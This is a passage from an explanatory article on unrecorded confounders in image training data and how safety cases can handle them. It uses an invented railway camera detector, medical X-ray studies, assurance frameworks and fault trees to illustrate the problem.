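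Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that someone reviewing errors has to spot the pattern by eye, and that a rare but dangerous group may produce too few errors to form one. Their alternative is to list the relevant subgroups in advance and label them all, which takes a lot of expert time and misses any subgroup that nobody thought to list. On the railway, a reviewer could look through all 100 missed people and see nothing unusual, because human viewers do not notice the difference in sharpening.

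### Confounders reported after release

CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays that researchers still use, has no drain labels of its own, as *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes. To study the shortcut, the paper uses other researchers' labels for some of the images and a second model, trained to recognise drains, for the rest. That model had an AUC of 0.84 on the 60 images used to check it, and the study discarded every image for which its prediction was uncertain.

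Other researchers often find unrecorded confounders after a data set is released. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) proposes a living review of medical imaging data sets, which researchers would keep updating as new findings appear. Its demonstration covers 16 data sets of skin lesions and chest X-rays and links them to 24 later contributions by other researchers, including reports of shortcuts, additional annotations and new data sets derived from the old ones. These 24 contributions can't be used to estimate how often shortcuts are discovered, because the demonstration is only a sample and many of the entries are not shortcuts.

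Later findings often fail to reach the people who use the data. CheXpert was first released without a datasheet, the standard document that describes how a data set was made. Some of its creators later helped write one, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that the original data set does not link to it, so a team that reads only what comes with the download will miss it.

A safety case that uses public data should include a search for problems that others have reported in the data since the release, and give the date of the search. If a railway collects its own images, nobody outside the project will have studied them, so a lack of published problems is no evidence that the data are sound.

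### Grouping images automatically

Reviewing errors by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having a program propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a simple method on the pneumothorax cases. They grouped the images by the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer, and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that could have led a reviewer to the problem. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the known subgroups. For example, images with metal hardware made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

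Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a more elaborate method to 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. They described each image by the tested model's prediction and by features from CLIP, a network trained on ordinary photographs and their captions, then clustered the images into 15 groups without using metadata. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by metadata such as sex, age and type of view.

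The wider range overstates what the method discovered. The algorithm uses the model's predictions, so it can group most of the confident positive ones together, and the group with an accuracy of 0.61 consists largely of these. The model labels almost everyone in this group as diseased, so it correctly identifies 98% of the diseased patients but only 2% of the healthy ones. No metadata column explained the model's high confidence in these predictions.

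In another group of images, the researchers kept seeing pacemakers, which were labelled in only 200 of the test images. After they retrained the model to do better on this group, its balanced accuracy on the labelled pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They found no explanation for several other groups, including two with similar metadata on which the model's accuracy differed by six percentage points.

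The method depends on features that may not capture the confounder. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages deep networks to ignore incidental variation between images, which is the variation such a search needs to detect. Ramos and colleagues found traces of the camera in general-purpose networks, but they were weak, and a clustering algorithm would probably group railway images by scenery and weather first.

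A person must also interpret the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that automatically discovered groups may mean nothing to a clinician. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI model for part of this work. The model sees X-rays in which the area that activates one internal feature is highlighted, and it scores from 0 to 10 how likely that feature is to be a spurious cue. Its instructions list drains, wires, image borders and burned-in text as examples, which are all well-known cues. A difference in sharpening affects the whole image, so highlighting an area would not help a person or a program identify it.

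### Testing a search on planted confounders

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a confounder if there were one. To measure that probability, researchers add artificial confounders to the data, train a model and count how many the search finds. The share found is the method's recall.

Bissoto and colleagues planted two artifacts, a hospital tag in the corner of the image and a set of bright vertical lines. Each appeared in 80% of the images with the disease and 20% of those without. The method produced separate groups for all four combinations of tag and lines. This is encouraging, but they tested strong, conspicuous artifacts and did not report recall. They also measured the groups' accuracy on a test set in which each artifact was equally common in diseased and healthy patients. A project team cannot build such a test set for a confounder it hasn't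 identified.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's method searches for sounds that recur in explanations of a model's decisions. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, a recall of 75%, but with only four cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. It described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut.

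That uncertainty matters when the search finds nothing. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that their model has learned a shortcut, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search has a recall of 75%, finding nothing lowers the probability of a shortcut to 20%, but if its recall is 19%, the probability falls only to 45%.

Some published scores look like recall but measure precision among a few top-ranked images. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six search methods on four image collections with known groups of errors. For each known group, it took the proposed group that matched best and measured the share of that group's ten most typical images that belonged to the known group. Domino, the method that Bissoto and colleagues adapted, scored between 0.44 and 0.75 on ordinary networks. It scored 0.53 on pictures of waterbirds and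 landbirds, where the background is the confounder. Yet only 5% of all the images in the matching groups belonged to the known ones, so a reviewer who looked past the first ten would have seen mostly unrelated pictures.

Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 0.78 and 1.0. It requires a network that predicts human-annotated concepts, such as wing colour, and then uses them to predict the label. For the bird pictures, the annotations included the background, which was the confounder. The score is therefore little evidence of whether the method can find a confounder that nobody recorded.

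The design of a test can also make a method look better than it is. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that searches do better when a model has only one planted weakness, whereas real models may have several. A planted correlation may also fail to harm the model's performance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used a benchmark of 886 trained models with planted problems, and found that some models did better than average on the images that were supposed to be hard for them. A tester therefore has to check that the model learned the planted correlation before counting a method's failure to find it as a miss.

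### When nothing in the data conflicts

Searches based on errors need samples in which the confounder and the label disagree. The railway has 1,000 of these among its 10,000 images. If every image of a person came from a new camera unit and every empty scene from an old one, a detector that relied on the signature would make no errors, so there would be nothing to review or group. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explicitly allows for associations this strong, and *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) says that they can arise in medicine when researchers pool data from institutions with different imaging protocols. A nearly perfect association is almost as hard to find this way. If camera and label disagreed in one image in a thousand, a test set of 2,000 would contain about two conflicting images, and errors on them would look like chance.

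The weak model's results could still suggest a confounder here, since a model too simple to recognise people should not be right every time. But someone would then have to work out what the model was using, with no conflicting images to compare.

The railway can measure how well its search works by planting confounders similar to the ones it fears. In each of several copies of its data, it could make a different faint change, such as a slight blur, a colour shift or stronger compression, to most of the images with people and few of the others. It would train a detector on each copy, confirm that the detector had learned to rely on the change, and pass the copy to a search team that did not know what the change was. If the team found all of 20 planted confounders, the railway could claim with 95% confidence that the search detects at least 86% of confounders of those kinds and strengths. If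 only four were planted and the team found them all, the railway could claim at least 47% with the same confidence.

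## What an assurance argument can claim about unknown confounders

Suppose the railway has audited its recorded columns, its search team has found nothing suspicious in the images, and the camera unit still has no column. The engineers must now write down what the safety case claims about confounders that nobody recorded. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a case can reflect uncertainty in its top-level claim as well as in its evidence. The railway has four claims to choose from:

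| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Absence claim | The data contain no unrecorded confounder. |
| Process claim | The project has tested or removed every confounder that a stated process identified. |
| Harm claim | Any remaining confounder would raise the failure rate by at most a stated amount, under stated assumptions. |
| Detection claim | The railway would detect a remaining confounder in operation before a stated exposure, such as a number of kilometres. |

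### Claiming that no confounder exists

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. The claim that confounders are absent rests on such an argument if its only support is that nobody found one. A search that finds nothing can still be evidence of absence, but how much depends on the search's recall, the share of existing confounders it would find.

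Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, recommend checking whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is its probability if the claim is false. The measure is 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way, and 1 when the evidence could not occur if the claim were false.

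Here the evidence is that the search found nothing. Suppose the search has a recall of r and never raises a false alarm, and the data contain either one confounder or none. The measure is then r/(2 − r), which is 0.75 for a recall of 86% and 0.10 for a recall of 19%. An audit of weather, time and place that finds nothing gives 0 for the camera unit, because it never examined the unit. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such numbers, but they think even rough answers, such as "low" or "high", improve the assessment of evidence.

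Even a search with high recall cannot establish that no unknown confounders remain. If the data contain three confounders and the search has an independent 86% chance of finding each, the chance that it misses at least one is 36%. The 86% also comes from planted confounders, so it does not measure how well the search finds kinds that nobody has thought of.

Taken literally, the absence claim is almost certainly false, because most visible properties in a finite data set will be slightly associated with the label by chance. If half of all images have some property, its frequency will typically differ by about one percentage point between the railway's 5,000 images with a person and its 5,000 without. Associations this weak may do no harm, so a useful claim has to address how much damage a confounder could do.

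Kaas argues in *Assuring AI safety* that a properly supported claim that an AI system is safe is a claim to knowledge, not just belief. The railway's engineers may believe that no confounder remains but are in no position to know it.

### Claiming that a process dealt with everything it found

The process claim is easier to support because it covers only the variables the project identified. Paterson and colleagues describe one such process, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In the third of its six stages, developers derive data requirements from the model's safety requirements. They then collect separate data for development, internal testing and independent verification, and check the data against the requirements.

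The top claim of the AMLAS data argument is that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. To support it, developers argue that the data requirements are adequate and that the data meet them. A justification report supports the adequacy of the requirements. For the data themselves, developers provide validation results on four properties, and the railway could pass on every one:

| Property | What developers must show | The railway's data |
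|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data represent the environment and system in which the model will work. | Both camera units are in use on the fleet. |
| Completeness | All identified features of concern appear in the samples for every class. | Each kind of weather, time and place appears with and without people. |
| Accuracy | Variations in gathering, processing and labelling stay within acceptable limits. | The labels are correct. |
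| Balance | Each class has enough samples. | There are 5,000 images of each class. |

Even recording the camera unit might not change these results. Completeness requires only that old units appear in images with people, and 500 such images exist. Balance concerns the number of images in each class, regardless of which camera took them. Neither property, as defined, requires the camera unit to be independent of the label. A project could add an explicit requirement that each camera unit take about the same share of the images with people as of the images without people.

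The definition of accuracy includes variations in how people gathered the data, so it could cover a difference between cameras. In Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example, however, the accuracy requirement concerns only the boxes that staff draw around the signs. The completeness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The listed values form 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. But all six features describe the scene rather than how the pictures were made.

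Fixing one shortcoming in the data can introduce a confounder. In the road-sign example, the dataset has too few pictures with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. If most of the added pictures showed one type of sign, any trace the image generator left in them would become associated with that sign. AMLAS requires a data generation log that covers collection, processing and augmentation, and this log is a good place to look for columns missing from the metadata.

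The process claim describes what the project did, so it can be true even when the data contain a severe confounder. The railway balanced every variable it identified, so its process claim is true despite the camera units. The claim's value depends on how well the process finds confounders. A safety case should therefore state who took part, which records they examined and why they stopped, so that a reviewer can notice, for example, that nobody consulted the workshop. Fault trees can make the search for confounders more systematic.

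Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument that works through a list, such as a list of hazards, proves its conclusion only if there is evidence that the list is complete. To get from the process claim to the absence claim, the railway would need to show that its process had identified every confounder, which is no easier than supporting the absence claim directly.

### What the SMIRK data evidence covers

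*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to a complete system, a pedestrian emergency braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. The demonstrator's developers wrote 20 data requirements, grouped under the four properties, and generated the data with scripts. Each of eight pedestrian figures appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake.

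Scripted data have an advantage over the railway's photographs, because the script records everything it varies. An auditor could read from the SMIRK scripts, for example, that every simple shape crosses the road at a right angle and at 4 metres per second, while each pedestrian figure does so in only 20 of its 616 scenarios. The auditor could then check whether the detector relied on where these paths place an object in the image.

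The developers also separated the data by pedestrian figure. The development data contain three of the figures, the internal test data two others, and the verification data the remaining three. A detector therefore cannot pass the tests just by recognising a figure it has seen before.

About 98% of the development images contain a pedestrian, and only 0.23% contain another object, always a cylinder. A model could therefore learn another shortcut, treating anything that stands out against the road and fields as a pedestrian. The internal test and verification data could expose this shortcut because they contain other shapes, on which such a model would raise false alarms. The developers acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of the negative examples.

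An unrecorded variable would be more likely to enter through something the scripts do not control. All three data sets come from the same simulator. Suppose the simulator drew animated people with slightly softer edges than rigid shapes. A detector could rely on the soft edges and pass every test, because the edges would look the same in the verification data. Soft edges would be a reliable sign of a pedestrian as long as SMIRK operated only in that simulator, but they would become a confounder if somebody reused the data for a real car.

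SMIRK's requirements also depended on who reviewed them. A formal inspection of the requirements document added two of the four robustness requirements, the two concerning the pedestrian's size and appearance, so the earlier list was incomplete.

### Claiming a limit on harm

The harm claim can cover a variable that nobody has thought of, but only with assumptions about how the system will operate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) explains that developers estimate a failure rate from samples, but that the actual rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs in service. The paper calls the unknown difference between the two rates the assurance gap.

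A railway detector that relies entirely on the camera signature misses 10% of the people in the test. In service, it misses 50% if half of all encounters involve old units, and 100% if all of them do.

To claim a lower maximum, the railway has to limit at least one of these quantities:

- the share of service in which the association could fail
- how much worse the detector would perform when it does fail
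- how often a missed detection would lead to an accident

With no limit on any of them, the only safe assumption is that the detector might miss everyone and that every miss might cause an accident. The railway can be more confident if it claims less, for instance by stating a higher maximum failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same trade-off for safety integrity levels, which run from 1 (low) to 4 (high). With some further assumptions, engineers who are 90% confident that a system meets level 3 might be 99% confident that it is better than level 2.

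Whether a second sensor counts as protection against accidents depends on the design. SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an imminent collision, the system checks the camera image and brakes only if it recognises a pedestrian. The radar therefore cannot compensate when the camera component misses a person.

Sensors can also share errors. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety argument relied on the combination for redundancy, but when individual sensors were out of calibration, combining them amplified their correlated errors.

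### Claiming timely detection

For the detection claim, the railway must assume that a failure would leave evidence and that somebody would examine it. When the detector misses a person, its output is the same as for an empty track, so the railway would learn of the failure only from another source, such as a driver's report. It must also assume that it can act on the report in time, and that any harm before then is acceptable.

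A program that looks for unusual images would probably not help. Half of the project's images came from old camera units, so a new image from an old unit would look normal. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds that it is hard to establish how well such programs work, because unusual inputs are rare and developers struggle to define them.

The stated exposure is meaningful only if the association would break during it. Suppose the railway initially runs the detector only on trains with new units and monitors it for 100,000 kilometres. That distance gives no information about how the detector performs with old units. If the workshop later fits an old unit as a replacement, the railway has to start counting again.

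A safety case can make both the harm claim and the detection claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that combining alternative arguments can increase confidence by reducing the assumptions a case depends on. The benefit is smaller when the arguments share an assumption. If the railway relies on one lidar, a laser distance sensor, both to prevent accidents and to reveal missed people, a fault in the lidar would undermine both claims.

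### An argument fragment for the train camera

The following fragment shows where an unrecorded confounder enters an argument. The 85% target is invented and would be far too low for a real railway.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In service, the detector finds the person in at least 85% of the frames that show one. |
| Evidence | The detector found the person in 900 of 1,000 test frames. |
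| Assumption | Apart from weather, time and place, which the project has balanced, service frames do not differ from test frames in any way that affects the detector. |
| Defeater | The camera equipment may have differed between the staged sessions and the routine runs. |

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which mean the evidence does not justify the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence against the claim itself. The defeater in the table is undercutting because, if the equipment differed, the test result might not apply in service, but the detector could still be good.

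Suppose the engineers then find in the workshop's fitting log that old units took all 100 frames in which the detector missed a person. They have a rebutting defeater for any fleet that includes many old units, and the railway must withdraw the claim or restrict it to trains with new units. Even on those trains, constant false alarms would make the detector unusable. If the log had shown that old and new units took equal shares of the images with and without people, the engineers could have dismissed the defeater.

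If the railway can neither find such a log nor take new test pictures with old units, the defeater becomes a residual doubt. The safety case must then include this doubt and a justification for accepting it, or the railway must change the system or its operating conditions.

Burton and colleagues say developers should argue explicitly for the inference in this fragment, that test results extrapolate to the whole range of inputs, even where the causes of failure are unknown. The same paper reports an experiment on what a test score may not show. The researchers trained a network to detect pedestrians and masked the lower half of the detected people in street scenes. In a test set of 383 images, selected internal features responded to the lower body in more than 80% of cases before masking and in 25% or less after it.

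Counting missed pedestrians and false alarms would not have shown what caused those errors, but the researchers had to suspect that the lower body mattered before they could mask it.

### Assurance deficits and residual doubts

An assurance deficit is an uncertainty that remains in some part of an assurance argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopts an earlier proposal by Hawkins and colleagues to examine these deficits in a separate confidence argument. Developers give grounds for accepting each piece of context, evidence and inference, identify its deficits, and explain why those deficits are too small to cause concern.

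The paper also describes four levels of uncertainty, which the train example can illustrate:

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world | Any one frame may happen to be easy or hard. |
| 2 | Limited confidence in a measured value | The 95% confidence interval for the 90% score runs from about 88% to 92%. |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | The test may leave out conditions that matter in service. |
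| 4 | Ignorance of how the system and its environment work | Nobody knows that the camera unit affects the detector. |

More test frames from the same source would reduce only the uncertainty at level 2. According to the paper, reliable numbers are impossible at level 4, and only someone outside with other knowledge of the system or its surroundings can resolve this kind of ignorance. On the railway, that person is the technician who fitted the cameras.

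Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues proposed a version in 2013 in which developers report how many of the identified defeaters they have eliminated. If the railway identifies possible imbalances in weather, time and place and eliminates all three, its score is three out of three. When the technician mentions the cameras, the score drops to three out of four, although the engineers now know more. The score measures progress through a list and cannot serve as the probability that the claim is true.

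Assurance 2.0 has a stricter criterion, which Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. Developers must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. They may accept residual doubts they have examined, but the argument is not indefeasible if there may be doubts they do not know about.

Taken strictly, this criterion seems to rule out any argument about data collected in the real world, since nobody can be sure they have thought of every confounder. A critic might add that a list of defeaters contains only those somebody thought of, so a long list of resolved doubts can make a case look stronger than it is.

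The critic is right that listing defeaters cannot show that the list is complete, but the list can include an entry for what may be missing. In an example about statistical testing, Bloomfield and Rushby name two doubts about probabilities obtained from experts. They are not sure that these are the only ones, so they add an entry called "other doubts" with no evidence to resolve it. This entry marks the step as not fully proving its conclusion. The railway could add the entry "an unrecorded variable may differ between images with and without people", which states the doubt without naming the variable.

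Doubt about unrecorded variables can dominate the overall uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a conservative rule that the doubt about a claim is no greater than the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims. Suppose the railway assigns a doubt of 2% to the labels, 3% to the test procedure and 20% to unrecorded variables, for a total of 25%. Halving the doubts about labels and tests would reduce the total only to 22.5%. The railway can justify the total only if it can justify the figure for unrecorded variables.

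A general entry also needs specific content. Gohar and colleagues found defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which they consider too vague to be useful. The railway should therefore accompany its entry with the measured recall of its search, the assumptions behind its harm claim and the exposure in its detection claim. This answers the critic only in part, because the entry stops readers from thinking the list is complete but does not make an unknown confounder any less likely.

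Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could find more specific defeaters by building a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. One strong defeater is enough for a countercase to succeed. A team trying to show that the railway's detector recognises the staging rather than the people would have good reason to compare the crews, trains and equipment used in the two kinds of recording.

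Once a team has found a defeater, later reviewers need to know how it arose and why the team considered it resolved. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and turned them into a standard form called a Defeater Card. The card records the part of the argument being doubted, the reason for the doubt, the contributors' expertise, when and where the problem occurs, the response and any residual risk. A reviewer of a railway's card could see if all the contributors were machine-learning engineers and nobody from the workshop had taken part. The card could also require a new assessment whenever the railway changes a camera.

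The evidence for these cards is limited. Gohar and colleagues applied them in two case studies, on a drone and a molecular program, and left user studies to future work. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team selects defeaters that make its case look strong. For example, a railway could complete thirty cards about rain and glare but none about the equipment. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect only that a combination of extensions to conventional assurance methods may help reduce the gaps in assurance for AI.

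### What standards and law require

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, explicitly addresses unknown hazards. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, developers verify the system in known hazardous scenarios and then look for unknown ones. They estimate how likely the system is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour, and accept the remaining risk if it is small enough. The estimate is closer to a harm claim and needs similar assumptions about conditions in service, but the process does not require an absence claim.

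*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* applies the same approach to training data. Unknown hazards can include inputs missing from the training and test data because developers thought some feature was irrelevant. A person photographed by an old camera unit is a similar case, although the railway's data contain a few such images. According to the paper, ISO 21448 is also the basis of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles.

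Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems. Providers must examine their data for possible biases likely to affect health and safety. They must also identify relevant gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. These duties are closest to a process claim, because a provider must look for shortcomings and deal with those it finds, but does not have to prove that no unknown shortcoming remains.

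Article 10 would not apply directly to the train camera if the camera were a safety component under EU rail legislation. The Act exempts such products from most of its high-risk requirements, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain new rail rules.

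## Using fault trees to list possible confounders

The railway's search for confounders missed the camera unit because nobody had a reason to ask the workshop about equipment. Fault tree analysis can give the engineers that reason. They start from a failure and work back through its possible causes until they reach ones they can check.

### How a fault tree works

The top event is the failure at the root of the tree. Analysts write down what could cause it, connect the causes with a gate, and repeat this for each cause. An AND gate means that the event above it occurs only if every event below it occurs, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Events that are not broken down further are the leaves. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues give the example of a car that hits the car in front if it is going too fast and does not brake hard enough.

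A minimal cut set is a combination of leaves that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any leaf were removed. In the car example, excessive speed and insufficient braking form the only minimal cut set, so preventing either would prevent the collision. If the analysts divide insufficient braking into worn brakes or an icy road, there are two minimal cut sets, speed with worn brakes and speed with an icy road. Slowing down would prevent both, but new brakes would prevent only the first.

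Fault trees can describe procedures as well as machines. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) propose applying a method from radiotherapy to clinical work that includes machine learning. Staff map the whole process, ask how each step could fail, draw a fault tree for the failures that could reach the patient, and focus their quality checks on the largest risks. They note that bad outcomes often come from the workflow rather than a technical fault. The railway's problem is of this kind, since both types of camera unit work properly.

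### A tree for the missed person

Nobody appears to have published a fault tree specifically for confounders, so the tree described here is an adaptation. Its top event is that the detector misses a person because it relied on a cue that held only in the project's data. Four conditions sit under an AND gate:

| Condition | Meaning | Camera unit |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | The variable differs between images with and without people. | New units took 90% of the images with people and 10% of the others. |
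| Trace | The variable leaves a trace in the image. | New units sharpen images differently. |
| Reliance | The model uses the trace. | Nobody knows until someone compares the results for the two units. |
| Change | In service, people appear with the value that mostly went with empty track. | Some trains in service carry old units. |

An audit measures imbalance as utility and trace as detectability.

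The top event occurs only if all four conditions hold for the same variable. If the camera unit is imbalanced but leaves no trace, and rain leaves a trace but is balanced, neither can cause the top event. A tree with separate events for "some variable is imbalanced" and "some variable leaves a trace" would give a false alarm in this case. The analysts therefore copy the four conditions for each variable they list and join the copies under an OR gate.

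Breaking any one condition blocks the top event for that variable:

- To break imbalance, the railway can have each type of unit take the same share of the images with people as of the images without.
- To break the trace, it can process the images so that both units' pictures look alike, though it is hard to be sure that no difference remains in the pixels.
- To break reliance, it can train a model that ignores the camera signature, and show this by testing it on people filmed with old units.
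- To break change, it can run the detector only on trains with new units.

Keeping old units out of service would prevent these misses but not the constant false alarms on trains with new units. Those need a second tree, whose top event is a false alarm on empty track. Removing the imbalance prevents both failures, because the signature then no longer helps to predict the label. The imbalance is therefore the best condition to remove, but removing it also depends most on having a complete list of variables.

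### Expanding the imbalance branch

Imbalance can enter wherever somebody made a decision about the data. An OR gate under this condition therefore lists the stages of the data pipeline, and at each stage the analysts ask whether the project treated images with people differently from images without. In the invented project, the answers might include these:

| Stage | Possible difference |
|---|---|
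| Site choice | The staged scenes come from different stretches of line. |
| Staging | The train runs more slowly when actors are on the track. |
| Hardware | The staged sessions use new camera units. |
| Settings | A technician refocuses the camera by hand before staged sessions. |
| Preprocessing | Software compresses the staged images more strongly. |
| Filtering | Staff delete blurred images of empty track but keep blurred images of actors. |
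| Labelling | The labelling program overlooks people in dark clothing. |

Under hardware, the engineers would list everything between the scene and the image file, such as the windscreen, the lens, the camera unit and its mounting. "Camera unit" becomes a leaf even if no engineer has noticed the difference in sharpening or heard about the new delivery. To check it, they only have to ask the workshop which unit each session used.

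The labelling leaf works less directly. If the program overlooks people in dark clothing, their images end up in the empty-track class, and a model can learn that a dark figure means an empty track. A program also drew the first boxes around people in RailGoerl24, the public rail data set with actors, which Tagiew and colleagues estimate saved up to 60% of the manual work. Staff then reviewed and corrected the boxes, which should have caught many such omissions.

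RailGoerl24 also shows why "hardware" needs more than one leaf. The project used a single camera model, but mounted it sometimes on the front of the locomotive and sometimes on the rear. The locomotive was always backing away from the actors, so Tagiew and colleagues warn that the data are unsuitable for models that process image sequences from a forward-moving train. If a project combined these recordings with forward-moving footage of empty track, such a model could distinguish the two by the direction of motion alone.

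The usual advice on preprocessing can miss the problem. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) says that developers must compress training, validation and test data consistently. The railway could follow that advice and still compress images with people more strongly than images without people in all three sets. The question in the fault tree is whether images with different labels were compressed consistently.

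Leaves of this kind have a fair chance of meeting the trace condition. Ramos and colleagues found that compression and camera model influence which images a network treats as similar. Zendel and colleagues cite an experiment by Torralba and Efros, who trained classifiers to recognise which data set an image came from. A project that merges data from several sources should therefore treat the source as a leaf.

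In addition to the seven stages, the tree needs an eighth branch for associations that exist in the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces many spurious correlations to distorted sampling or measurement, but adds that not all biases arise when people select data. For example, trespassers may be more common near stations on the line where the railway collected its data. A faithful sample would contain that association, but it might not hold on another line.

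### Sorting the leaves

Once the engineers have a list of leaves, they can sort it by what they are able to find out about each one:

| Group | Leaves in the railway example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Weather, time of day, stretch of line | Audit the column. |
| Recoverable | Camera unit, train speed, compression, blur, overlooked people | Fill in the column, then audit it. |
| Unrecoverable | Manual focusing that nobody noted down | Film new images without the difference, or carry a residual doubt. |

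Some leaves take more work to recover than others. The workshop's fitting log gives the camera unit for a whole session at once, and the train's data recorder may give its speed. A short program can read the compression settings from the image files. Somebody has to look at the pictures to find blur and overlooked people, as Oakden-Rayner did when she recorded which X-rays showed a chest drain.

A sample is often enough to decide whether a leaf needs a full column. If staff check for blur in 500 images with people and 500 without, they can estimate the difference in blur rates to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is easily precise enough to reveal an imbalance like that of the camera units, but not to establish whether a two-point difference exists.

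If engineers can imitate a leaf of the fault tree, they can test directly whether the detector relies on it. *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (Reiter, Zeller and colleagues, 2021) compares fault trees with simulated errors, because the trees otherwise depend on subjective assumptions about how failures spread. The railway could take images of people from new units, alter the sharpening to match old units, and run the detector again. If the detector now misses most of the people, it relies on the sharpening. If it still finds them, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

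A leaf's group can change with time. Before filming, the railway could have recorded the focus setting by asking the technician to write it down. After filming, that leaf is unrecoverable. The fitting log would also become unrecoverable if the workshop discarded old logs before anybody asked for them. The engineers should therefore draw the tree before they collect data, and again when they know what happened.

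### Removing confounders during collection

Tagiew and colleagues dealt with one leaf of the fault tree, blurred faces, during data collection by asking the actors to agree to leave their faces unblurred, which they did. They call a model that detects the blur instead of the person a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

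The evidence on whether models do this is mixed. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) examined models that locate points on the human body in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Blurring or masking faces in the training data reduced their accuracy score by more than 10%, probably because the models had learned to associate these alterations with a human body. The same paper found that anonymising faces had no significant effect in its other data. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) trained two kinds of object detector on original and anonymised driving images, tested them all on originals, and found no statistically significant loss in performance from anonymisation.

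In the fault tree's terms, altered faces can be imbalanced and leave a clear trace without the model relying on them enough to lose accuracy. A project cannot easily predict whether its own model will rely on them that much. Asking paid or volunteer actors for consent to use their unaltered faces takes little effort compared with finding out later, although a railway that films the public may not have this option.

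The railway can also remove many possible confounders at once, including some that are missing from the fault tree. At each staged session, the crew could film the same stretch of track from the same train shortly before the actors step onto the track. The camera unit, focus, compression, weather and any dirt on the lens would then be nearly the same in images with and without people. If the train backs away while filming the actors, it should also back away at the same speed while filming the empty track.

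Paired filming does not remove differences that the actors bring with them. Safety staff might stand beside the track only when somebody is on it, so the crew should also film them beside the empty track. If every actor wears a warning jacket, a model can learn to detect jackets, which trespassers seldom wear. RailGoerl24 includes actors with and without jackets. Paired filming also shows empty track in fewer places than routine runs would. Adding images from routine runs to the training data would bring back the imbalance, so the railway might reserve them for measuring false alarms.

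Assigning the camera units at random is weaker than it sounds, because the railway assigns a unit to each session, not to each image. If it tosses a coin for each of 20 staged sessions, the share with new units will typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points, however many images each session produces. Using both types of unit in every session avoids this imbalance, but only for a variable that somebody has thought of.

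### Published trees for data and perception

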